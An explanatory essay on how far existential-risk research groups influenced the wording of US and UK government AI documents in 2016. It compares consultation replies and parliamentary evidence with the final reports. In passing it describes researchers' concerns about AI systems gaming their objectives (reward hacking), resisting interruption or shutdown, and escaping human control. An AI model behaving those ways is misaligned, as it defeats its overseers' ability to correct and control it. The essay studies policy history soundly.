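# How existential-risk language about AI reached government texts before 2023

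## The groups, the documents and how influence on wording can be tested

Before 2023, governments wrote about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly in terms of growth, jobs, privacy and defence. A few official texts also discussed a more remote worry, that machines far more capable than people might one day escape human control and do irreparable harm. In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the White House view that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), which ministers presented to Parliament in September 2021, stated in a sharply different tone that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

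Staff at a handful of small research organisations concerned with human extinction answered consultations, gave evidence, advised officials and sometimes took temporary posts in government. Their wording may have entered these texts as a result, but this is hard to show because officials seldom publish their drafts.

### The vocabulary

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher most closely associated with the term, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or permanent and drastic damage to what that life could become. This wording is close to that of *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study the University of Oxford wrote to document the effects of his research. For AI policy, it is enough to define an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.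 The second half of the definition covers a future in which people survive but machines hold power over them permanently. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not qualify if the rest recovered.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, a definition very close to the one the White House used in 2016. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A non-aligned system pursues something else, like a cleaning robot that learns to hide a mess instead of clearing it up. The British sentence reflects the worry that a system nobody can switch off or outwit could fail in the same way.

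Existential-risk language is wording in an official text about superintelligence, loss of human control over AI, alignment, or AI as a cause of catastrophe or extinction. The definition excludes passages on bias, privacy or lost jobs, and much of what officials call "AI safety". When the National Science and Technology Council wrote about safety in 2016, for example, it mostly meant the engineering problem of making machines behave predictably outside the laboratory. The definition does include passages that mention superintelligence in order to dismiss it.

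### The groups

An existential-risk group is an organisation whose stated purpose includes studying or reducing existential risk. Five of them matter most here.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving FHI researcher, recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* how it grew from a director and three salaried researchers to a peak of about 40 staff before closing on 16 April 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started at Cambridge in 2012. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, CSER staff members Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes describe its subject as risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, works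 on the technical problem of keeping very capable AI to its intended goals. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), another American non-profit, funds research and convened influential AI conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), formerly Alpenglow, is a London think tank that brings this kind of research to British officials. FHI staff helped write *Future Proof*, CLTR's 2021 report on the UK's resilience to extreme risks.

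The five groups were linked through staff, advisers and funding. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's founding executive director. Bostrom advised CSER and sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board. FHI researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants. A phrase in a CSER submission may therefore have come from FHI, and a match with an official text may be evidence of the network's influence without establishing which group supplied the words.

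### Who holds the pen

The person who drafts a government document often influences its wording more than the minister who signs it, and where that person works depends on the kind of document.

Officials write agency reports. For the 2016 White House report, a subcommittee drawn from federal departments developed the text, and a more senior committee reviewed it and concurred. The public could contribute through workshops and a request for information (RFI), a notice in which a US agency invites anyone to answer listed questions. People who replied commented on topics rather than on a draft. Some agencies do publish drafts for comment, which lets anyone compare the draft with the final text.

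A select committee is a group of parliamentarians who examine a department or a subject and report on it. Anyone may answer a House of Commons committee's call for written evidence, according to the UK Parliament's *Guidance for giving evidence to a House of Commons select committee*. After the hearings, the chair commissions a draft. Members first discuss its structure and an outline of the recommendations, in what the UK Parliament's *Select committee reports* calls heads of report discussions, and the committee's staff then write it. Witnesses take no part in the discussions or the drafting. Members go through the draft in private and, under the procedure in the UK Parliament's *Considering and amending reports*, can change it informally if everyone agrees. The published minutes mainly record disagreements that went to a vote, so a sentence about superintelligence that no member opposed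 could be added or removed without any record in the minutes.

The responsible department then has to write a government response to the committee, normally with a target of two months. The UK Government's *2014 Osmotherly Rules* (2014), which guide officials in their dealings with committees, allow for consultation inside and outside government. A formal reply that contains new policy, affects other departments or looks politically controversial will probably need collective agreement among ministers. Consultation and collective agreement give many people the chance to soften the wording.

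The names on a national strategy are little help in working out who wrote a given sentence. The Office for AI, a government unit, published the British strategy of 2021. The digital and culture secretary presented it to Parliament, and two secretaries of state signed forewords. The AI Council, a body of outside experts, gathered evidence and ran a survey with the Alan Turing Institute.

Outsiders may write the text of an expert-group guideline themselves. The European Commission's *Establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) sets the rules for such groups in the EU. Members adopt reports by consensus if possible and otherwise by simple majority, and those who vote against or abstain may attach their reasons. Observers may join the discussion with the chair's permission but may not help formulate the advice, so their attendance does not prove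 that they influenced the text. The Commission must publish agendas, minutes and participants' submissions, with some exceptions. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the independent group that was given the task in June 2018 of drafting AI ethics guidelines. The group released a draft that December. The consultation page, the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), records more than 500 comments by the deadline of 1 February 2019.

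In Britain, government lawyers draft the government's own bills, but an outside group can help write a bill that a backbench MP or a peer introduces. Rios Rojas and colleagues describe how researchers can do this by preparing a briefing paper, winning allies in Parliament, and then using the templates and drafting support that a parliamentary office offers. Once the bill is before Parliament, only members can amend it, and they do so on the public record.

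UN officials draft the Secretary-General's reports, and outsiders advise when asked. According to Sandberg, Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, advised the Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. Such advice may leave no public record.

### Five tests of influence

Claims that a group "shaped" a text can rest on very different kinds of evidence. Five tests, listed here from weakest to strongest, help sort that evidence.

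1. The input came first. An outside text cannot have shaped an official one that predates it, but passing this test proves very little. The White House received 161 replies to its 2016 RFI before the report appeared, and they contradict one another. In the extracts in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), Bostrom asks for research on machines that do not resist interruption, while the US Chamber of Commerce puts fears of rogue AI down to a misunderstanding of the technology. Both passed.

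2. The author had access to the people drafting. A meeting, a hearing, an advisory post or a secondment (a fixed-term loan of staff to government) would each do. Access is opportunity and no more. As evidence of Bostrom's effect on policy, the University of Oxford points to a meeting on biomedical risk that he advised in 2009. A report of that meeting later circulated at a session of a US presidential commission on bioethics, where speakers cited him several times. That is real access, yet it does not identify one sentence that the commission wrote differently.

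3. The official text cites the input. Now somebody on the drafting side evidently knew the source, and Rios Rojas and colleagues include citation in government reports among the usual indicators of policy impact. But a footnote vouches only for the sentence it hangs on. If officials cite a group's paper on forecasting, that is no evidence about where their paragraph on extinction came from. Officials also cite work they disagree with.

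4. Distinctive wording matches. The weight here falls on "distinctive". By 2016 the words "aligned" and "superintelligence" were already too common to identify anyone: the White House heard one or the other from OpenAI, from Boeing and from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which raised superintelligent AI in order to report that most researchers were sceptical of it. An odd turn of phrase is better evidence, and a copied mistake is better still.

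5. A draft changed after the input. This takes two dated drafts and a comment that falls between them. The case is strongest if the commenter asked for that particular change, the new draft uses the commenter's words, and nobody else made the same request. With 500 comments on the table, ruling out everybody else is slow work.

A text can pass a strong test of influence but fail a weaker one, such as citation, because officials often take a suggestion without citing it. Missing records are not evidence for or against influence. If a government has published no drafts, for example, outsiders cannot check whether the wording changed between them.

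Matching wording is probably the evidence that most often misleads people about influence. In an invented example, a charity writes to a parliamentary committee in March that advanced AI could be "the last exam humanity sits", and one of its staff testifies in April. In July the committee's report warns of "the last exam humanity sits". The charity's evidence came first, the charity had access to the committee, and the phrase is unusual. But a February newspaper column had the same words in its headline, and both the charity's author and the official who drafted the report had read it. The committee's sentence would have been the same without the charity. The match would have been evidence of the charity's influence if the report had also repeated an error, such as a wrong date, that appeared in the charity's evidence but not in the column.

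An official could have picked up the vocabulary from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller that the press discussed widely, without reading a single submission. In that case Bostrom, who was FHI's director, would still have influenced the text, but through his book rather than the consultation reply.

### Three ways for an input to succeed, or seem to

Suppose the evidence of influence is good. It remains to ask what the group obtained, and there are at least three possible outcomes.

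Officials may adopt the wording and mean by it what its author meant. They may also adopt a recommendation without its wording. For example, a group might ask for work on controlling superintelligent machines, and the government might fund research into "robust" or "trustworthy" systems that covers some of the same problems. A search for the group's vocabulary would then find nothing, although the group got part of what it wanted. Officials may also adopt the wording to play the risk down, in which case the search would find many matches even though the group may have failed to persuade them.

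The White House report of 2016 shows that these outcomes can occur in the same passage. It described machines beyond human control and people "extinct at worst", remarked that science fiction had long told such stories, and concluded that the concern should not drive policy. It also recommended investing in research on longer-term AI capabilities and how to manage the challenges. MIRI, which had submitted its own response, singled out that recommendation and called the result "very promising".

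## Consultation replies compared with the final text: the White House in 2016

The White House report of October 2016 is unusually well suited to testing whether consultation replies influenced a government text, because the questions, the replies and the final report are all public, though the drafts are not. Anyone can check whether a phrase in the report had already appeared in a reply, who else was using it at the time, and whether officials were already using it before the consultation began.

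### Five months from announcement to report

Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), started the process on 3 May 2016. He announced four public workshops and a working group of officials from across the federal government. The risks he mentioned ranged from lost jobs to the difficulty of "predicting and controlling how complex technologies will behave". Fortune (2016) covered the news the same day and highlighted displaced workers and autonomous weapons.

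OSTP and its partners held the four workshops in Seattle (law and governance, 24 May), Washington (social good, 7 June), Pittsburgh (safety and control, 28 June) and New York (social and economic effects, 7 July). They added a fifth at an entrepreneurs' summit in Palo Alto, California. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared on 27 June in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It listed eleven topics, starting with law and governance, the public good, "safety and control", and social and economic effects. Later topics included research gaps, training and data sets, and the last invited people to raise anything else. People had until 22 July to reply, and officials would not consider replies longer than 2,000 words. Officials wrote that the workshops and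 the new subcommittee's work "may feed into" a public report, but made no such statement about the replies.

Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 replies on 6 September. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the report. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at OSTP, was the subcommittee's executive secretary and the named contact for the RFI. So the replies reached people close to the drafting, which cannot be shown for many consultations.

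The figure of 161 slightly overstates the number of respondents. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's published compilation, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists one man three times in a row and X, the research lab formerly called Google X, twice. Some respondents sent essays with references, while one wrote only that officials should use "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

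The finished report is dated 12 October, less than twelve weeks after the deadline for replies. In that time the subcommittee had to read the replies, agree on a text of about 50 pages and get it through a more senior committee. Part of the text may well have existed before the replies arrived.

### Where "safety and control" came from

Existential-risk researchers had been writing about the control of advanced AI for years, but their replies cannot explain the third topic on OSTP's list, because it was already in the RFI they were answering. The first four topics in the RFI repeat the themes of the four workshops that Felten had announced in early May. The Kurzweil Library's *White House to study benefits and risks of AI* (2016) gave the dates of those workshops on 13 May, six weeks before the RFI.

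The hosts in Pittsburgh explained what they meant by the phrase. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), many technical leaders believed that the main limit on using AI was a lack of confidence that it would behave safely. The organisers' example was a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. Spice (2016), writing for the university's press office in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, similarly argued that AI will benefit people only as far as they trust it. This argument is about getting products into use, but "control" can also refer to controlling a machine cleverer than its owners, so engineers and philosophers with different concerns can use the same word and attend the same meeting.

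An earlier influence is still possible. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been out for two years, and FLI had held its Puerto Rico conference in 2015. President Obama told *Wired* that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" about superintelligent machines, in remarks that MIRI reproduced. Such conversations might have persuaded someone at OSTP that safety deserved its own workshop. No published document shows that they did, and the hosts' explanation accounts for the title without them.

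The workshop, held as two events, still gave the groups some access. OSTP co-sponsored the public day on 28 June, when 17 experts spoke from universities, companies including Microsoft, Google and Uber, and agencies including the Pentagon's research arm. None of them represented an existential-risk group, though Jason Matheny, who ran the intelligence agencies' research body, had once worked at FHI. The day before, Carnegie Mellon held a smaller technical workshop without White House sponsorship. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists nine speakers for it, including Felten and Richard Mallah of FLI.

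Mallah shared a panel with Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, and Tom Mitchell, a professor there. Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, spoke in the next session. He was the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a new paper about accidents that machine-learning systems might cause. In its report, the National Science and Technology Council mentioned Amodei's appearance at the Pittsburgh workshop and Moore's view that the best protection against unforeseen behaviour is to list the bad outcomes and test for each one. The university's list shows Moore and Amodei speaking only on the technical day, the day before the public event, so the drafters evidently used material from the technical sessions. They did not mention Mallah or FLI.

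### What the groups asked for

Two people from MIRI replied. One of them, Andrew Critch, argued that machine learning had advanced quickly partly because researchers build something and see what happens, and he thought this a poor way to approach a superintelligent machine. He wanted the people who would build one to learn a "security mindset", the computer security habit of attacking your own system to find loopholes. He also wanted work to begin on a theory that could predict such a machine's behaviour before anyone ran it, even in a test.

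Nate Soares, MIRI's director, began his reply by saying that researchers feared a machine would pursue its programmed goals too well when those goals differed from what people had meant, not that it would wake up and rebel as in films. He recommended research combining machine learning, the mathematical study of idealised agents, and program verification, which means proving that software meets its specification. He wanted policymakers, in the long term, to give developers reasons to cooperate instead of racing, and he advised against broad regulation.

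Bostrom's reply for FHI was the most specific. He described four research topics as "shovel ready":

- Scalable oversight: keeping a learning system on course when people can give it little or no feedback.
- Interruptibility: removing any incentive for a machine to resist when someone tries to stop it.
- Reward hacking: preventing a machine from taking its objective so literally that it does damage, for instance by causing problems in order to earn a reward for solving them.
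- Value learning: inferring what people want without asking them directly, even if they are not perfectly rational.

He asked the federal government to fund this field and named six researchers who could help officials understand it. He also suggested that the drafting subcommittee work with outside groups already assessing the risks, including his own.

Anthony Aguirre replied for FLI. He compared AI to the stories of the genie and King Midas, because a machine can also carry out a request literally and miss its purpose. He expected that as systems became more effective, people seeking efficiency would come to depend on machines they no longer understood and cede control to them. He asked for more funding for several research agendas, including FLI's, MIRI's and the one in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

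Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who co-founded CSER, recounted how the mathematician I. J. Good had tried to estimate the value of an "ultraintelligent" machine. Good took an estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the economy, £100 billion, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might instead cause an enormous loss.

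Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, described aligning AI with its users' values as a problem for "the very long term". He suggested that public funding could let researchers start on it early.

The replies from the existential-risk groups and OpenAI were mild. In the extracts that MIRI republished, they wrote about objectives, oversight and grants, and none used the word "extinction". Members of the public were blunter. One man, who signed himself "Citizen", asked whether officials had seen *Terminator* and described a machine that understood how people could turn it off and did not want them to, which is roughly Bostrom's point about interruptibility. Another warned of "super intelligence in hands of a few". Even Boeing's respondent, Manuel Beltran, wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Any frightening phrase in the final report would therefore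 not obviously have come from the existential-risk groups.

### What the sceptics asked for

Two scientific societies told OSTP that the public misunderstood AI. After reporting researchers' scepticism, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) warned that "false perceptions of threat" should not lead anyone to curtail research. Sven Koenig, replying for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), blamed the media for mixing successes and failures with "science fiction stories" and the opinions of celebrities. He wrote that most experts thought superhuman AI was decades away, if it came at all. He worried about exaggerated hopes as well as exaggerated fears, because disappointment could also set off a backlash and make the field lose momentum.

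The other sceptics were more concerned with regulation. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued that nobody had quantified the risk of a runaway AI and that officials should therefore avoid alarming language about it. He thought doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that a machine can acquire a will of its own. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University urged the government to keep embracing "permissionless innovation".

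Day's argument works against the danger as films portray it, but not against the version Soares put forward, in which a machine with no will or consciousness does harm by following a badly chosen goal. Hagemann's argument is harder to answer, because the groups gave officials no probability they could check. But it concerns how officials should talk, and it is compatible with funding research. Hagemann quoted FLI with approval on supporting safety research rather than slowing the technology down.

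The two sides also agreed about regulation. Soares opposed broad intervention almost as plainly as the Chamber did. The final text said that the commenters' general consensus was against broad regulation of AI, but MIRI and its critics shared that view, so the statement doesn't show which side won the argument over superintelligence.

### The passage on general AI, phrase by phrase

The final text has about a page on general AI and superintelligence. It begins with what it presents as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". Koenig's reply contains nearly the same estimate. But researchers had also told officials at the outreach events that they saw no clear path to general AI, and hardly anyone in the field would have disputed that in 2016. The sentence could have come from Koenig's reply, from the events, or from neither.

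The drafters next described the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Good coined the term in the 1960s, and Price's reply mentioned him, but the drafters did not. They also left out Keynes and the uncertain sign, and they offered "singularity" as an alternative name, a word that Koenig had used to play the idea down. By 2016 the idea was so well known that they could have written the paragraph without Price's reply. In a note they added that such explosive growth might not even be possible.

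The report described machines that "exceed the ability of humanity to understand or control". Aguirre had written that some systems were likely to "exceed human understanding" and that people would cede control to them little by little because it is efficient. The report's wording is similar, but it describes a different mechanism, in which computers "exert control over many critical systems" and havoc follows. If the drafters consulted Aguirre's reply, they kept some of its vocabulary but left out its reasoning about why people would give up control.

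The drafters also left out Soares's correction. The passage doesn't mention that a machine could do harm by pursuing the wrong goal, which was the main point the groups wanted officials to understand. It goes straight from great intelligence to catastrophe, with humans "extinct at worst". After their aside about science fiction, the drafters mentioned that influential industry leaders had recently raised the same fear. Musk was presumably one of them. The passage cites no source for the extinction clause or for the leaders' statements.

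The framing here is closer to the sceptics' replies than to the groups'. AAAI had warned against "dystopian futures", and the drafters called the scenario "a dystopian vision". Koenig had paired "science fiction stories" with celebrity opinion, and the drafters paired the same phrase with the pronouncements of industry leaders, who may include some of the same people. Each resemblance is weak evidence on its own, because the words were all in common use, but together they suggest that officials were at least comfortable describing the worry in its critics' terms.

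The final text then asserted that the right policies for the near and medium term would be "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. AAAI had come close to this when it said that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. Whether the claim is true depends on how much of the work on today's machines carries over to much more capable ones. Bostrom's reply gives the claim some support, because reward hacking and weak oversight are already problems in ordinary learning systems. Critch's reply gives a reason to doubt it. If trial and error works well for improving today's systems but would be disastrous for building a superintelligent one, a government that attends only to today's systems will encourage the wrong habit. The drafters did not address this objection. They said only that tackling present risks was the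 best way to build capacity for later ones.

The research advice that MIRI welcomed appears only in the body of the report. None of the 23 numbered recommendations contains the words "general AI" or "superintelligence". The closest recommendation on research is that the government prioritise "basic and long-term AI research". The report justifies this on the economic grounds that companies have little reason to pay for such work themselves.

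The best match between a reply and the report concerns a different subject, safety engineering. AAAI asked for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and wrote that it could learn much from safety practice in other branches of engineering. The drafters headed a subsection "AI Safety Engineering", wrote that experience with aircraft, power plants and bridges "has much to teach AI practitioners", and recommended that professionals work towards a mature field of that name. The two texts share a fairly distinctive phrase and the same argument, but AAAI had asked for research funding and the drafters offered none.

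Even this does not prove that the reply influenced the final text. The drafters credited the safety engineering theme to the Pittsburgh workshop, where AAAI's president, Tom Dietterich, spoke. AAAI had co-hosted the Washington workshop with the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research. Wright (2016) announced in *The Future of AI* that the consortium had also replied to the RFI. Organisations that took part in the workshops also submitted replies, which may have added little to what officials had already heard from them.

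### Whom the drafters credited

In the report's 82 notes, the National Science and Technology Council named two replies, from DeepMind and Human Rights Watch, both concerning autonomous weapons. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory, had asked for a treaty banning such weapons and had not raised superintelligence. In the main text, the drafters credited commenters collectively with two points, the case against broad regulation and the need for a more diverse AI workforce. They credited the workshops with far more: concerns about fairness and transparency, calls for research funding, and most of the discussion of safety and control.

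The drafters wrote that several speakers had referred to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and they quoted its five problems at length, including the example of a cleaning robot that hides a mess. The replies from FHI, FLI, Google and X had all cited the paper too. Bostrom's list helps to separate, at least roughly, the paper's influence from that of the replies. The report includes scalable oversight and reward hacking, which are in both his reply and the paper, but omits interruptibility and value learning, which are in his reply but not among the paper's five problems, so the drafters were evidently working from the paper.

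The paper still had ties to the groups. Four of the six researchers whom Bostrom recommended to OSTP co-wrote it. One of them, Paul Christiano, held a research grant from the Future of Life Institute, according to its *2016 Annual Report*. People connected to the groups therefore supplied ideas to the report's safety chapter, but through a paper about household robots written largely by industry researchers. A Google employee presented it to an audience of engineers.

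The section on forecasting contains the clearest citations of the groups' own work. It cites a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, in which half the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Bostrom also cited the survey in his reply, but the drafters probably didn't copy the reference from there, because they dated the survey 2014 and he dated it 2016, when a book containing it came out.

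The drafters also used a paper on failed AI predictions by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. MIRI claims the paper as its own, and it is not in FHI's list of references. The three had reviewed 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 and found that forecasters tended to expect general AI within about 20 years. The drafters put this in a note on how hard forecasting is. They used a finding from the existential-risk network to support caution about anyone's predictions, including those of worried researchers. That is a fair use of the paper, but it doesn't show that the network had persuaded them.

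The report's notes cite FLI once, for a web page titled "AI Safety Conference in Puerto Rico". The main text leaves "safety" out of the name, calling the event the "Future of AI Conference" and describing it as a gathering of experts who came to predict the future of their field. FLI later told its supporters that the "White House AI reports" had cited its open letters of 2015. The notes to this report cite neither letter, but FLI wrote "reports" and may have been including a companion plan for federal research that came out at the same time.

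Before they heard from anyone, officials had already said in the RFI that the new subcommittee would monitor "technology milestones". At the workshops and related meetings, they asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. Some suggested watching for a single system that can handle a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others would look for one method that replaces several, and still others for a solution to a specific technical problem, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another.

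The three resulting recommendations were that the subcommittee track milestones and report to senior officials, that the government watch progress abroad, and that companies tell the government when a milestone looked close. Obama similarly told *Wired* that there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" for general intelligence. The recommendations were the nearest the administration came to a policy on superintelligence. They overlap modestly with Bostrom's suggestion that the subcommittee consult outside groups about possible futures, but the drafters turned to industry for updates and gave those groups no role.

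The National Science and Technology Council wrote in the conclusion of its report that AI must remain "consistent with human values and aspirations". The report contains little else about alignment. Goodfellow, Aguirre and AAAI had all written about aligning AI with human values, so the sentence can't be traced to a particular source.

This evidence suggests that the groups' papers influenced the final text more than their replies did. The page on general AI would probably read much the same if FHI, FLI and MIRI had sent nothing to OSTP in July 2016. Their replies may have reassured officials that the subject deserved a page, but the sceptics and the man who asked about *Terminator* had also raised it.

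### The second consultation, in 2018

Two years later, under a new administration, officials ran a similar consultation on updating the companion research plan of 2016. NITRD (2018), the office that coordinates federal computing research, opened the RFI on 26 September and closed it on 26 October. In principle this is a better experiment than the first, because the public was responding to an existing plan. A researcher can compare the 2016 plan with the 2019 update and look for signs of the replies in the changes.

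NITRD posted 46 replies, and none came from the existential-risk groups FHI, MIRI, FLI or CSER, so replies from those four cannot explain any change to the long-term safety wording in the 2019 update. Unchanged wording would not show that the groups had lasting influence either, because officials who update a plan tend to keep whatever nobody has asked them to remove.

Of the organisations that had urged the White House in 2016 to prepare for AI far more advanced than existing systems, only OpenAI replied again. The others may have been busy elsewhere, or may have concluded from 2016 that replying was not worth the trouble. Three of their critics, AAAI, the ACM and Hagemann (for the Niskanen Center), also replied again.

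## Evidence to British parliamentary inquiries, 2016 to 2021

Parliamentary committees make influence easier to trace than the White House did, because their reports cite written submissions and numbered questions from hearings in footnotes. Readers can see who supplied a quotation and check whether the committee kept its original meaning. The fullest British example is an inquiry into robotics and AI by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Its report came out on 12 October 2016, which is, by coincidence, the date on the White House report.

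### What MPs asked, and who replied

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) that it took up the subject after the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It opened the inquiry in March 2016 and asked about jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. The list did not mention the long-term future of AI, so anyone who wanted to submit evidence on superintelligence had to treat it as a social, legal or ethical issue.

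The committee received 67 written submissions, five of them from the existential-risk network. FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project sent one jointly. The Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, also sent its own. Huw Price and Simon Beard, both of CSER, coordinated their replies, though Price wrote in a personal capacity. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, sent the fifth and was the only one of the 12 witnesses at the hearings who came from an existential-risk group.

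In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Price told MPs the story of Good and Keynes that he would send to the White House three months later. He also quoted Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines eventually "to take control". Price's case for acting early did not depend on a date. He argued that companies and governments would keep moving towards more general AI by default, because each step would be worth money or useful for security. Nobody could say how long this would take, so a single well-timed intervention was not possible. Price therefore asked for a "standing body" under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to monitor and advise on the long-term future of AI. He wanted its remit to be explicitly long-term because he expected more immediate concerns to take up all its attention otherwise.

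AAAI, the American-based scientific society that also answered the White House, replied jointly with UKCRC, an expert panel of British computing researchers. They wrote that any danger from superintelligent AI was many decades off, if it existed at all, and that machine intelligence had not improved exponentially as computer hardware had for 50 years. They worried more that people would see a narrow system do something impressive, such as win at the board game Go, and overestimate how much other machines understood.

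Price also thought that AGI might be decades away. The two replies differed on whether such a distant and uncertain danger already deserved official attention, and slow progress in the past doesn't settle that question.

### The hearing of 24 May 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) shows that MPs came to the hearing with existential risk already in mind. In her first question, the chair, Nicola Blackwood, quoted Elon Musk's comparison of developing AI to "summoning the demon" and contrasted it with the view that general AI was still decades away. Nick Jennings, who represented a Royal Society working group on machine learning, agreed that general AI was an extremely long way off.

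Other members kept returning to the theme. Jim Dowd asked whether the public feared the creation of something people could not control. Graham Stringer apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question". Jennings answered that nobody in the room would be troubled by such a machine in their lifetime. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, thought that too much science fiction would distract MPs from jobs and growth. When Stringer pressed the panel on the more distant future, Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, said that good regulation would prevent such scenarios. Dowd then asked whether engineers could build in something like Asimov's laws. Blackwood closed the session by bringing the discussion back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

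All this happened before Cotton-Barratt spoke. The committee already had the joint submission, and some members may have read it. But they quoted Musk and Hollywood, and the simplest explanation is that they had picked up the worry from popular media, as most people did.

Cotton-Barratt appeared on the second panel with Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. Cotton-Barratt reported that in several surveys the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought they still knew the technology better than outsiders.

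He advised legislators not to try to settle the long-term questions yet. He said they should write rules for existing technology that would still work if machines became far more capable, because early arrangements tend to stick. He conceded that for most technologies it would be too early to do research of this kind, since a machine is easier to study once somebody has built it, but he made an exception for AI because its effects could be so extreme. He also asked the government to support work on making machines act in line with human interests, which might turn out to be easy or hard.

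Chris Green, an MP, introduced the technical term when he said that in years to come people would want "a value alignment" between machines and human moral codes, and asked how anyone would design it. Cotton-Barratt replied that researchers were still drawing up their agendas. Green may have found the phrase in a submission or in a briefing from the committee's staff, and either would suggest that the researchers' vocabulary had reached Parliament. The committee did not use the phrase in its report.

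### How the committee used the groups' evidence

The committee's conclusions match the groups' evidence most clearly on Britain's standing. Cotton-Barratt told MPs that a "small but growing research community" was at work, that the UK was "world-leading" and that it had "the intellectual leadership". He named FHI, CSER and the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Price directed. The committee quoted him, then concluded that the UK was "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI" and could provide "global intellectual leadership". It repeated the point in its summary. AAAI and UKCRC had called the country "well placed" to oversee ethical issues, and the committee used that phrase too, but its words about intellectual leadership are recognisably Cotton-Barratt's.

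At the hearing, he was describing researchers who worked on "more general and powerful artificial intelligence", which he thought could transform society and deserved study even if it was decades off. The committee's report left out this context and quoted him in a passage on the governance of robotics and AI in general, after several pages on driverless cars, biased photo software and hospital data. A reader would assume that the Oxford and Cambridge centres specialised in those topics. The press notice, which WiredGov republished as *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, moved further from what he had said. After the claim of intellectual leadership, it mentioned British start-ups that had worked on voice recognition, predictive keyboards and autonomous vehicles.

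This passes four of the five tests of influence: the evidence came first, its author had access, the committee cited him, and the wording matches. But the MPs adopted a compliment to the researchers and left out the worry that had brought those researchers together.

The committee treated transparency similarly, and would almost certainly have discussed it without FHI. It credited Cotton-Barratt with observing that nobody really knows how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the best human player. In the transcript he attributes the point to an earlier panellist, evidently Stephen Muggleton of AAAI, and the committee's footnote also cites Muggleton's answer. Cotton-Barratt supported "meaningful transparency" in how machines reach decisions, as did Dave Coplin of Microsoft and the roboticist Alan Winfield, and the report quotes all three. One of Cotton-Barratt's reasons was that people would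 need better tools for understanding very advanced machines before letting them act alone. The committee was more concerned that patients might not accept a diagnosis that nobody could explain.

Other citations were still further from the network's main interest. The committee quoted the Global Priorities Project on why automation might not reduce employment in the long run, and Cotton-Barratt on privacy in healthcare. It cited Price only to support the statement that general AI did not yet exist. It twice cited a 2015 lecture at CSER by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, both times on the limits of existing machines. About a dozen of the report's 212 footnotes cite the groups, which makes them look influential but reveals very little about whether MPs shared their concerns.

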